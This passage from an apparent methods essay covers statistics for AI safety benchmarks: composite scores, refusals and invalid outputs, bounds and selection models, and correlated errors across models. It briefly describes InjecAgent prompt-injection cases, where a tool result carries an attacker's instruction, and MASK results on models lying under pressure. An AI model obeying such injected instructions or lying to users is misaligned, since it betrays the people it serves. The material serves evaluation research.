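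The composite gives developers an incentive to favour risky guesses over safe stops. Suppose an agent that cannot finish a task can either stop safely or make a guess that succeeds safely 10% of the time and causes harm otherwise. Stopping scores 0, while guessing scores 0.1 on average. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that fixed metrics invite gaming. The composite is harder to game than a safety rate alone, because neither refusal nor recklessness is enough to score well, but it can still be gamed.

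Some composites also account for how safe each success was. Lyu and colleagues multiply each safe success by exp(−λ × cost), where cost is the run's average safety cost per time step and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, OpenVLA-oft's score drops from 0.42 to 0.35 and ACT's from 0.20 to 0.12. ACT loses a larger share of its score because more of its safe successes were close calls. A safe failure still scores zero, and evaluators have to choose λ.

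The four-cell table counts a needless email and a leaked diagnosis as the same violation. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on yes-or-no rates, while only 36 distinguished levels of severity. Splitting violations into minor and severe would give the table six cells.

For most purposes, it is better to publish the four counts than only the composite, completion under policy, because readers can compute the composite from the counts but not the reverse. A leaderboard can still rank agents by the composite if it shows the counts next to it.

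## Refusals and invalid answers that hide one of the outcomes

The four-cell table cannot classify a run that shows only one of its two outcomes. When a language model refuses a question, the refusal may be safe, but it does not show whether the model would have answered correctly. A garbled reply contains nothing to judge for safety, although automated judges usually label it anyway. The runs that show both outcomes are not a fair sample, because outcomes are not missing at random. Refusals are most common on risky questions, and garbled replies tend to come from weaker language models.

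### Invalid outputs in InjecAgent

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang et al., 2024) has 1,054 test cases in which a tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction. For example, an agent looks up reviews of a dentist, and one review contains an instruction to book an appointment. A program then checks whether the agent's next step carries out the instruction. The program cannot judge this when the output breaks the required format, repeats the previous tool call or has no real content. *InjecAgent* excludes these invalid outputs from its main score because an agent that cannot produce a usable step has not resisted the attack.

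Excluding invalid outputs can reverse a result. Llama2-13B produced valid output in only 1.7% of cases (about 18), and the attack succeeded in half of those. That made it the fifth most vulnerable of 30 agents when only valid outputs were counted. Over all cases, attacks on it succeeded 0.9% of the time, the lowest rate of the 30.

Wang and colleagues met the same problem in their audit, where 22 language models faced the same 300 InjecAgent cases. They published the robustness rate (the share of attacks that failed) for valid outputs, and also what it would be if every invalid output counted as a successful attack or as a failed one. Five of the 22 show the range:

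| | Valid outputs | Robust, valid outputs only | Invalid counted as attacked | Invalid counted as robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 82.7% | 94.0% | 77.7% | 95.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.3% | 76.9% | 61.0% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.3% | 31.2% | 26.3% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.7% | 31.9% | 12.3% | 73.7% |

GPT-4.1-nano ranks second of the 22 language models on valid outputs but eighth if invalid outputs count as successful attacks, while o3-mini moves from eighth to third. More capable language models generally gave more valid outputs (a correlation of +0.55), so dropping the invalid ones removes more evidence about the weaker language models. But even GPT-5, a strong language model, gave a usable verdict on only 20.1% of the records in R-Judge, the audit's test of recognising unsafe behaviour. Wang and colleagues required 90%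 on R-Judge but set no such minimum for InjecAgent.

### Fine-tuned language models that stop making sense

Broken output can also make a language model look more dangerous than it is. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small language models (Llama 1B and 8B, Qwen 4B and 8B), training them further on examples of one task. They used five harmless datasets and four settings of LoRA, a method that needs little compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, and they saved a version after each of five passes through the data. They measured capability on the four datasets whose answers a program can check.

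The safety test put 1,840 unsafe questions from four benchmarks to the saved versions. Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to classify content, labelled each response as safe or unsafe. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model (here GPT-2) predicts a text, was used as a sign of incoherence.

Training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, raised Qwen 4B's accuracy from 78.2% to 86.9%. Its measured rate of unsafe responses also rose, from 27.0% to 48.7%, and Qwen 8B's rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the responses and found that versions trained on ARC often answered the safety questions with a single letter, as if they were multiple-choice too. Llama Guard labelled many of these letters unsafe.

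A single letter cannot help anyone commit a crime, so if nine tenths of Qwen 4B's responses were single letters, at most 10% could have been harmful, whatever Llama Guard reported. The error could also go the other way. Training on BoolQ, where every answer is true or false, lowered Qwen 4B's reported rate of harmful responses to 5.2%. If those responses were also single words, the low rate is as poor a measure of safety as the high one.

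Incoherent answers also make it harder to evaluate SafeLoRA, a remedy that adjusts the trained weights to keep them closer to the language model's earlier safety training. SafeLoRA reduced the ARC-trained Qwen 4B's unsafe rate from 48.7% to 5.8% and lowered its accuracy by only one point. Some of the drop in the unsafe rate may have occurred because answers became readable, not because they became safer.

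Judges disagreed even when responses were unlikely to be incoherent. For versions trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, Vishnubhotla and colleagues added a second judge that checks only whether a response complies with the request. Its compliance rates were generally higher than Llama Guard's harmfulness rates, because an answer can comply without being harmful. For Llama 1B, compliance rose during training while harmfulness fell.

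Invalid answers sometimes exclude a whole language model from the results. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) omits a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B from its DeceptionBench results because the model could no longer produce the required format. An average over the remaining models then covers only those that could still produce it after training.

### Honesty when there is no belief

MASK can score a language model's honesty only if the model holds a belief about the proposition being tested. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,500 examples, each about one checkable proposition. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for example in a press statement. The model is also asked about the proposition three times in neutral prompts, with two further indirect questions if the proposition is true-or-false. If the neutral answers agree, they count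 as the model's belief. An LLM judge extracts the position taken in each answer, and a program compares the positions. Accuracy measures whether the belief matches the truth, and honesty measures whether the statement under pressure matches the belief.

A language model with no consistent belief cannot lie by this definition, and one that evades the question under pressure has not lied either. Both cases raise the main honesty score (S), which is 1 − P(lie). Accuracy (C) is the share of all examples on which the model has a correct belief, so a missing belief lowers C while raising S. This pushes the correlation between them in a negative direction.

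The last column below is calculated from the published rates and includes only cases in which the language model was either honest or lying:

| | Honest | Lie | Neither | 1 − P(lie) | Honest, if honest or lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 44% |
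| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 18% |

Llama 3.2 1B had a correct belief in only 23% of examples, yet it beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the main score. Among cases where each model took a position, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores higher.

Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −0.60 between the main score and the computing power used in training, across 27 language models. They suspected that examples where a model had no belief might explain it, so they recalculated the score without those examples. The correlation became weaker but stayed negative. They interpret this to mean that larger models more often lie about the additional facts they know than refuse or tell the truth.

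That correction leaves each language model with its own set of examples. A small one keeps mainly those about well-known facts, where pressure to lie may work differently. Item difficulty therefore no longer cancels when the analyst compares two language models. The analyst can restore the cancellation by using only examples where both have a belief, but the result then applies only to facts that the weaker one knows.

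Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a prompt can change what a language model believes as well as what it is willing to say, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answer to a neutral prompt may be honest. They also question whether a language model playing a role assigned by the prompt is trying to deceive anyone.

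Later studies have used different denominators. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses normalised honesty, which leaves out examples with no identified belief. On that measure, Meta's Code World Model scored around 45% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives Llama 3.3 70B a "fraction of honest answers" of 53.6%. In the original MASK results, the model was honest in 24.7% of examples and avoided lying in 55.1%, so the 53.6% probably counts evasions and examples with no identified belief as honest. Altering the model's internal activations raised the score to as much as 81.2%. If the score does count evasions as honest, that gain could come from more honesty or from more evasion.

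### Worst-case bounds

Bounds assume the least of the methods for handling missing outcomes. Let v be the share of valid runs and r the success rate among them. The overall rate is v × r if every missing outcome was a failure, and v × r + (1 − v) if every one was a success. An agent with 38.7% valid outputs and 90% robustness among them could have an overall robustness rate anywhere from 0.35 to 0.96.

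Charles Manski brought bounds of this kind into econometrics around 1990. They require only that the missing outcome has a value. Their width is 1 − v, so adding items makes each end more precise but doesn't narrow the interval. Llama 3.1 8B's interval is 61 points wide and overlaps Claude 3 Haiku's, even though Claude 3 Haiku was 45 points more robust on valid outputs. The bounds still settle some comparisons. For example, o3-mini's 87.3% is above the highest possible rate for Llama 3.1 8B.

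An analyst can narrow the interval by assuming that the invalid runs would have been no more robust than the valid ones. This assumption, which cannot be tested with the data, lowers Llama 3.1 8B's upper bound from 73.7% to 31.9%.

Bounds on the association between C and S can be wide enough to include both signs. Suppose a language model refuses 300 of 1,000 questions, and all refusals count as safe. The rows show the two extreme assumptions about what it could have answered:

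| Runs | Correct and safe | Correct, unsafe | Wrong, safe | Wrong and unsafe | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered questions only | 350 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 2.3 |
| Refused answers all correct | 650 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 4.3 |
| Refused answers all wrong | 350 | 150 | 400 | 100 | 0.6 |

If a benchmark scored refusals as wrong answers, as in the bottom row, capability and safety would appear to conflict, even though they are positively associated among the questions the language model answered.

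The same approach works when a language model's whole score is missing. Two language models had no usable result on AgentHarm, the test of compliance with harmful tasks, so Wang and colleagues tried every pair of values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The partial correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety, estimated at +0.72, stayed positive throughout, ranging from +0.46 to +0.78. Its uncertainty, however, depended on the missing scores. When both were set to 0.90, the interval from resampling developers ran from −0.22 to +0.90, which includes zero.

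### Two-part models and item response trees

Two-part models, which health economists use for medical spending, split the process into two regressions. One predicts whether a run produces a scorable answer, from all runs. The other predicts whether the answer is correct, from the answered runs only. Let V = 1 if there is an answer. Then

P(answered and correct) = P(V = 1) × P(C = 1, given V = 1)

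The data identify both factors without any assumption about the missing runs. But to apply the second regression to questions the language model refused, the analyst must assume that, among questions with the same regressor values, refused ones are no harder than answered ones.

Suppose an imaginary language model, Dogwood, takes a test in which half the questions are easy and half are hard. It would get 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right, so it would score 60% if it answered everything. Instead, it answers all the easy questions and a random fifth of the hard ones. It therefore answers 60% of the questions and gets 80% of those right, which is 48% of the whole test. The worst-case bounds on its score if it answered everything are 48% and 88%. A two-part model that ignores difficulty would estimate that score as 80%, but one with difficulty as a regressor would recover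 the true 60%.

Analysts seldom know the difficulty of each question in advance. Item response trees estimate it from the answers of many language models. The method comes from psychological testing, where people also skip questions, so its use here is an extrapolation. Each branching point in the tree has its own latent trait for every language model and its own difficulty for every item:

P(V = 1) = logistic[θ(V, m) − d(V, i)]

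P(C = 1, given V = 1) = logistic[θ(C, m) − d(C, i)]

Here θ(V, m) is language model m's readiness to answer and θ(C, m) is its capability. The function logistic(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) turns any number into a probability. The two traits can be correlated across language models, and the two difficulties can be correlated across items. To fit the tree, the analyst enters each answered run as two rows of data, one per branching point, and each refused run as one row.

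Trees can have more branches. For the fine-tuned language models, the first branch could separate coherent from incoherent replies, and only coherent replies would be judged for safety. For MASK, the first split could be on whether the language model has a consistent belief. If it does, one branch would cover whether the belief is true, and another would cover whether the language model takes a position under pressure and, if so, whether it is honest. Evasion and ignorance would then affect separate traits instead of both raising the honesty score.

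A tree model estimates a refused item's difficulty at the second branch from the language models that answered it. If every language model refuses the item, there are no answers from which to estimate that difficulty.

The tree fails when refusal depends on something the traits and difficulties do not capture. Suppose Dogwood refuses every hard question it would get wrong and answers the rest. It still answers a fifth of the hard questions, but now gets all of them right. An analyst who extrapolates from those answers would conclude that Dogwood could answer every hard question correctly, and would put its overall score at 95% instead of 60%.

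### Selection models with correlated errors

James Heckman developed his selection model in the 1970s to study wages, which economists observe only for people who have jobs. It lets the unexplained part of answering be correlated with the unexplained part of the score. For run i,

V\*(i) = z(i)′γ + u(i), with an answer only if V\*(i) > 0

Y(i) = x(i)′β + ε(i), seen only if there is an answer

The errors u and ε are normal with correlation ρ, and u has variance 1. If ε has standard deviation σ, the expected score among answered runs is

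x′β + ρσ × M(z′γ), where M(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t)

M is the inverse Mills ratio, and φ is the normal density. The last term is the selection bias, which is large when an answer was unlikely, since only an unusually favourable error could have produced one. Heckman's two-step method first fits a probit regression for whether a run is answered, then calculates M for each answered run and adds it as a regressor for the score.

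For correct-or-wrong answers, the model becomes a bivariate probit in which refusal merges two of the four cells. The remaining three cells give only two independent proportions, but the model has three unknowns even without regressors: the chance of answering, the chance of being right if made to answer, and ρ. Dogwood answered 60% of the questions and got 48% of all questions right. If it had to answer every question, its implied score would be 88% at ρ = −1, 80% at ρ = 0, 60% at ρ = 0.71 and 48% at ρ = +1. All four values of ρ fit the data perfectly, and the highest and lowest scores are the worst-case bounds.

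To choose between them, the analyst needs a variable that affects whether the language model answers but not whether its answer would be right. Economists have to search for such a variable, but evaluators can create one by randomly giving some runs a system prompt that encourages answering. Without one, the estimate of ρ depends on the curvature of M, and M is nearly linear over much of its range, so small departures from normality can change the estimate drastically.

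Suppose the encouraging prompt gets the original Dogwood, which chooses hard questions at random, to answer 80% of them. It then answers 90% of all questions and gets 57% of all questions right. The worst-case bounds on its score from these runs alone are 57% and 67%. The selection model, fitted to both prompts, estimates about 57%, with ρ near 0.77. The true score is 60%, and more data would not remove the error, because Dogwood's two kinds of question do not produce normally distributed errors. Most of the information here comes from the randomised prompt, and the bounds from it are more trustworthy than the selection model's single estimate.

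The prompt must also not change correctness. An instruction to answer everything might cause a language model to make more errors or to use more of what it knows, and either would bias both the bounds and the selection model. Wording that affects only the refusal of risky topics is less likely to change correctness, but an evaluator should check this by comparing the model's correctness on questions it answers under both prompts.

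### Choosing the target

Dogwood has three capability scores, each appropriate for some purpose. It gets 80% of questions right when it answers, would get 60% right if made to answer every question, and gives a useful answer to 48% of questions as deployed.

Someone deciding whether to trust a given answer needs the 80%. Someone choosing an assistant needs the 48%, perhaps with some credit for refusals that prevent harm. The 60% matters for dangerous capabilities, because a user who gets around the refusals gains access to whatever the language model knows. It is also the right figure to use when estimating how capability and safety are related as traits, because the other two already reflect the tendency to refuse. The 80% and the 48% can be calculated directly from the data, but the 60% requires bounds, a tree model or a selection model.

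Attack tests require the same choice. *MetaPI* (2026) uses several denominators for its attack success rate. The main one includes all planned attacks, a second excludes only those that demonstrably never reached the agent, and a third, used for diagnosis, includes only runs that received a score. If an invalid tool call does nothing in practice, it counts as a failed attack on the model as deployed, and Llama 3.1 8B's robustness is 73.7%. That figure would no longer be valid if a developer repaired the output format, because the repaired calls might carry out the attacker's instruction.

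Some missing outcomes have no clearly defined value. Medical researchers face this problem when they compare patients' quality of life after a treatment and some patients have died. Similarly, a language model with no belief about a fact cannot be honest or dishonest about it, and forcing it to guess would not create a belief. Worst-case bounds and selection models do not make sense in such cases, so it is better to report how often the model has a belief and how honest it is when it does.

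When replies are incoherent, the evaluator can instead rewrite the safety questions in the format the language model was trained on, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest. For a version trained on multiple-choice questions, the option it picks could then show how safe it is. This measures the risk in the setting where people would use that version, but not what it would write if someone restored its ability to produce full sentences.

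## Language models that make the same errors

The mixed model for ToolEmu and the covariance formula for two paired gaps both assumed that one language model's residual errors are unrelated to another's. That is doubtful, since language models learn from overlapping text and many are retrained copies of one another. Cross-model error correlation is the tendency of two language models to err on the same items. It limits how much an analyst can learn from a panel, because forty language models that share their errors can provide far less information than forty independent ones.

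### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors in three datasets. Two contain language models' answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The first, from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the second, from HELM, covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 résumé-job pairs by hand.

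Two accurate language models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore measured how often two models picked the same option when both were wrong. They then regressed this rate on features of the pair.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Agreement if wrong options were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |
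| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

On HELM, accuracy matters much more than the developer, so choosing strong language models from different companies does not ensure that they make different errors. The printed standard errors are too small because they treat the 60,726 Hugging Face pairs as independent, although each language model appears in 348 of them. The developer and architecture effects on Hugging Face are more than 20 times their standard errors, so they would probably remain significant after a correction. The developer effect on HELM is less certain because it is under five times its standard error.

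Some pairs of models are near-duplicates, so including both in a panel adds almost no information. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 picked the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Both models have an accuracy of 77.99% in the Stanford AIMS Lab's response matrix, *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*.

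For the résumés, Kim and colleagues subtracted the human rating from each language model's rating and correlated these residuals. The correlation was about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies, and sharing a company added 0.02, which was not statistically significant. The 0.65 is probably too high as an estimate of how correlated the models' own errors are, because any error in the human rating enters both residuals. If the models erred independently and the human error had half the variance of each model's error, the residuals would still correlate at 0.33.

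Agreement on wrong options also doesn't measure the correlation between failures across items, which is what the analyst needs for C and S. Two language models could pick the same option whenever both are wrong, yet be wrong together no more often than chance. Nor can this agreement be applied to a label of safe or unsafe, which has no wrong options to agree on.

Tempting wrong options and faulty answer keys also raise agreement between models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for tempting options by estimating, from the other language models in the panel, how often two wrong answers to a given question would match. Faulty scoring is harder to remove. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four language models gave the same answer to each of six problems and were marked wrong, but two of those six answers were correct and only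 in an unexpected format.

### Later measurements

Other studies have found overlapping errors outside multiple-choice tests. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five language models 500 calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between their pass-or-fail scores. Madhyastha (2025), in *Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models*, compared 17 newer models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, on multiple-choice questions, instruction following and mathematics. Madhyastha measured overlap by dividing the number of items that both models got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. The overlap varied considerably between pairs of models and between tasks, but this ratio also depends on the error rate. For two models whose errors are independent, it is 11% if each fails 20% of items and 43% if each fails 60%.

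*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions. However, even excellent forecasters with nothing else in common would have correlated errors, because the same unlikely events would surprise them all.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found much less shared structure. Ali tested whether some groups of questions tend to be right or wrong together, as they would if they needed the same missing knowledge. Across 24 language models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one model, Llama-3.2-1B. After Ali removed the effect of letters on guesses, only a marginal excess remained, partly tied to two pairs of near-duplicates. Within one model, independently drawn answers showed no such structure,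 but it appeared when all questions in a pass shared a random seed or a set of worked examples. Evaluators can therefore create correlated errors through the way they run a benchmark.

These results differ partly because the studies use different baselines. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that excess agreement depends on how much agreement an analyst would expect between unrelated language models, and whether that expectation allows for item difficulty. It also depends on which language models and items are in the sample.

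### Two meanings of independent errors

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured independence in two senses on the same data. Fifteen open-weight language models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. The error of an answer is the number of powers of ten by which it misses the true value, with a sign showing whether it is too high or too low.

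Each error can be split into the language model's overall bias, its average deviation on that item, and a residual for the single answer. In the four-part equation, the average deviation on the item is b + c and the residual is e.

When a language model answers the same problem repeatedly, its errors are nearly independent after adjusting for the item and the run. The residuals of two answers correlated at between −0.010 and +0.032, depending on the language model. The adjustment for the run is needed because some runs used a different prompt. Without it, the correlation reached 0.65 for Qwen3-8B, which fits Ali's finding about shared prompts.

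The mean errors of different language models on the same items are strongly correlated, with an average correlation of 0.827 over the 105 pairs of models. A few problems with extreme answers inflate this figure, and measures that limit their influence give 0.64 to 0.67.

Both results can hold because they condition on different information. Once an analyst knows that a language model overestimates a particular quantity by a factor of 100 on average, seeing one more answer that is too high doesn't help predict the next. An analyst who doesn't know this can still use one language model's overestimate to predict another's.

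The cause of the shared errors is unclear. All 15 language models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but removing this trend still left correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 in their errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 items where the answer key might be wrong, and leaving them out reduced the average shared error by only 5.3%. Similar training text and the wording of the problems remain possible explanations.

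Shared item errors do little harm when an analyst compares only two language models on the same items. Paired differences remove b, and a standard error computed from those differences already reflects any correlation between the two c terms. The covariance between the capability gap and the safety gap also accounts for this correlation if the analyst computes it from the two differences on each item instead of using the earlier formula, which assumes independence. Comparing more than two models requires an explicit assumption about the errors.

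### Error structures and their tests

For one outcome, the errors of M language models on an item have an M × M covariance matrix. In the table, I is the identity matrix and J is the all-ones matrix. F has 1s on its diagonal and wherever two language models belong to the same family or developer, and 0s elsewhere. Λ has a row for each language model and a column for each shared factor, and D is diagonal. The Kronecker form covers both outcomes, so its matrix is 2M × 2M.

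| Structure | Matrix | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | σ²I | Breusch–Pagan test on all pairs of language models |
| Common item effect | τ²J + σ²I | Check whether pairwise correlations differ by more than sampling error |
| Blocks | τ²J + φ²F + σ²I | Shuffle the family labels and recompute the within-family excess |
| Shared factors | ΛΛ′ + D | Compare eigenvalues with those from simulated data |
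| Kronecker product | R ⊗ Σ | Likelihood ratio against an unrestricted matrix |

Language models' errors are almost never independent, because items differ in difficulty. The Breusch–Pagan statistic for testing independence is the number of items times the sum of the squared correlations over all pairs of models. Even if all ten correlations between ORCA's five language models were 0.38, the lowest value reported, the statistic would still be 722, well above the 5% threshold of 18.3.

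A common item effect gives every pair of language models the same correlation, τ²/(τ² + σ²). This describes the Fermi data fairly well. Pairs from the same family correlated at 0.833 and pairs from different families at 0.825, a difference that chance could easily produce. To look for anything beyond the item effect, analysts often subtract each item's average and correlate what remains. But with M language models, the subtraction pushes every correlation towards −1/(M − 1), so the baseline for seven models is −0.17 rather than zero.

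Blocks let related language models share additional errors, as the Hugging Face results suggest. Shuffling labels is a suitable test because it keeps each language model's whole row of correlations together and so doesn't treat the pairs as independent.

Unlike a common effect or blocks, a shared factor can represent strong language models that share errors across developers. It does this by giving the errors of each pair of models a correlation equal to the product of the models' loadings (for errors scaled to variance 1). If strong models have loadings of 0.8 and weak ones 0.3, the errors of two strong models correlate at 0.64, those of two weak models at 0.09, and those of a mixed pair at 0.24.

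A single factor can't always account for the errors that models share. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), LLM judges chose the better of two answers on the RewardBench benchmark. The correlation between the errors of frontier judges from different providers was 0.42, but between a frontier judge and an open-weight judge it was only 0.07. The open-weight judges also shared more errors with each other than with the frontier judges, so the two groups need separate factors.

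Good fit is weak evidence for a flexible structure. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) fitted six factor structures to items from the Hugging Face leaderboard, then assigned the items to benchmarks at random and refitted the structures. The flexible structures could still fit well. They also ran score tests, which estimate how much the fit would improve if the structure allowed one more pair of errors to correlate, and found that some pairs of items still had correlated errors under all six structures.

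### What the Kronecker product forbids

With C and S next to each other for each language model, the Kronecker form is R ⊗ Σ. R contains the correlations between language models, and Σ is the 2 × 2 matrix for the two outcomes. For language models m and n, this means

cov(C of m, C of n) = R(m, n) × σ(CC)

cov(S of m, S of n) = R(m, n) × σ(SS)

cov(C of m, S of n) = R(m, n) × σ(CS)

Dividing each of the first two lines by its variance gives R(m, n), so under this form two language models must share safety errors exactly as strongly as capability errors. The form therefore cannot represent a pair that learned the same wrong facts but had different safety training, which is plausible when one company retrains another's base model.

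Suppose two language models' errors have a correlation of 0.5 for capability and zero for safety, all variances equal 1, and capability errors are uncorrelated with safety errors. A maximum-likelihood fit with the Kronecker form gives a correlation of 0.27 for both kinds of error. The estimated standard error is then 17% too large for the capability gap between the two models and 11% too small for the safety gap.

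A sum of Kronecker products avoids the restriction:

J ⊗ Σ(b) + F ⊗ Σ(f) + I ⊗ Σ(ε)

This is the ToolEmu mixed model with a family term added. If the family variance is positive for C and zero for S, models in the same family share additional capability errors but no additional safety errors. For 12 language models, the sum has nine parameters, the Kronecker form has 80 and an unrestricted matrix has 300. The sum has the fewest parameters because it treats all families alike.

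Estimating a separate correlation at each level still takes a lot of data. *Computational Typology* (2025) applies a model of this kind to human languages, estimating the correlation between two grammatical properties at the level of language families and at the level of single languages. The estimate for single languages is 0.50, with an interval from −0.67 to 0.98.

### The effective number of language models

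If n errors have equal variances and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as an average of

n(eff) = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent errors. The survey statistician Leslie Kish popularised this formula in the 1960s. For forty language models with a correlation of 0.3, it gives 40/12.7, or about three. An analyst who assumed independence would report a standard error 3.6 times too small. More language models barely help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, here 3.3.

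When LLM judges make the same errors, a panel of them provides fewer effective votes than it has members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven families were worth about two effective votes when classifying how pairs of sentences relate. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 on similar tasks. Both studies used sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some shared errors may be reasonable readings that differ from the chosen label.

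The figure of three applies only to a mean, such as the average safety of language models in general. If every pair of the forty models is equally correlated, the part they share cancels out of comparisons and rankings, just as item difficulty does. It also cancels out of the correlation between capability and safety totals, so that correlation is estimated as precisely as it would be from forty independent models.

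Clustering by developer does reduce the precision of that correlation. With k language models per developer, and within-developer correlations ρ(C) and ρ(S) for the two totals, the effective number when capability and safety are unrelated is approximately

n / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ(C) × ρ(S)]

If the correlation between language models from the same developer is 0.6 for both the capability and safety totals, forty models from eight developers provide about as much information as 16 independent models. Detecting a capability–safety correlation of 0.3 would then take about 210 language models instead of the 85 calculated earlier. If developers differ in only one of the two totals, the product of the two within-developer correlations is zero, and clustering has almost no effect on the number of models needed.

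### Allowing for shared developers

Clustered standard errors sum the residuals of all language models from one developer and then square the sum, which accounts for any correlation within a developer without assuming its form. They need a few dozen developers to be reliable, and tend to be too small with nine, as in the audit by Wang and colleagues.

Resampling by developer draws whole developers at random with replacement and recomputes the result each time. It works for statistics without a convenient formula, such as a partial rank correlation, but it needs many developers. With nine, each resample leaves out about three on average, and the results can depend heavily on how often the largest developer appears.

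Random effects give each developer a deviation drawn from a normal distribution. They can handle items and developers together and show how much variance each contributes, but the analyst must choose the right grouping and accept the assumption of normality. They work with fewer developers than the other methods need, although the estimates remain rough. Even if evaluators measured nine developers' averages perfectly, the standard error of the variance between developers would be about half that variance.

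With only a few developers, random effects are usually the better choice for a mean, and leaving out one developer at a time is a useful check for any statistic. All these methods assume that different developers are independent. Accurate language models from different companies share errors, which violates this assumption, and grouping by developer cannot correct for it.

### Where the variance on a leaderboard comes from

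The best grouping may not be the developer at all. Hardy and colleagues analysed more than 4,000 submissions to the Hugging Face leaderboard, many of them fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. They call this pseudo-replication, because such entries look like separate observations but partly repeat one another. They split the variance of scores on six benchmarks by source:

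| Source | Share of variance | After allowing for size |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% | 46.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Architecture | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Deployment type (such as chat-tuned or merged) | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Residual | 15.0% | 11.3% |

Interactions between the sources make up the rest. The benchmark share exists because some benchmarks are harder for all models, which doesn't affect rankings. Without it, contributors account for about 15% of the remaining variance and architecture for about 7%. "Contributor" covers who submitted an entry, how well they documented it and whether it is still available, so the 15% is not the effect of a developer's skill.

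Kim and colleagues found that a shared architecture mattered slightly more than a shared company on the same leaderboard, which seems to contradict Hardy and colleagues' result. But Kim and colleagues studied which wrong answers pairs of language models chose, while Hardy and colleagues studied how high the scores were. A base model may largely determine which facts its descendants get wrong, while later training changes their overall scores. An analyst modelling item-level errors should therefore try grouping by base model, and one modelling total scores should try grouping by contributor. All six benchmarks measure capability.

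### Evidence from safety outcomes

The most direct evidence on shared safety failures comes from *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), which tested seven language models on 6,000 prompts. Of 41,944 responses, 1,535 were harmful. If the language models had failed independently, each at its own rate, about 1,380 prompts would have produced at least one harmful response. Only 509 did, and all seven language models failed on 18 of them. These totals imply that the average correlation between two language models' failures is at least about 0.3.

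Much of that correlation may be a common item effect, since some prompts are more dangerous than others, but there is also a sign that models from the same family tend to fail together. On 43 prompts, all three language models from Google's Gemma family failed and no others did. If the seven models were interchangeable, each of the 35 possible trios would be equally likely, and at most about 14 such prompts would be expected. Gemma's higher failure rate (5.55%, against about 2.2% for the others) explains some of the excess.

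Language models that judge safety also share errors. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of answer pairs with safety labels, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an average correlation of 0.41 between the errors of six frontier models used as judges. At that correlation, the six provide about as much evidence as two independent judges. A panel of judges therefore protects the safety score S from judging errors less than its size suggests.

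*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that average rates of refusal and harmful compliance vary less within model families than between them, but with few generations per family, neither difference was significant (p = 0.07 and 0.14). Average rates also don't show whether models fail on the same items.

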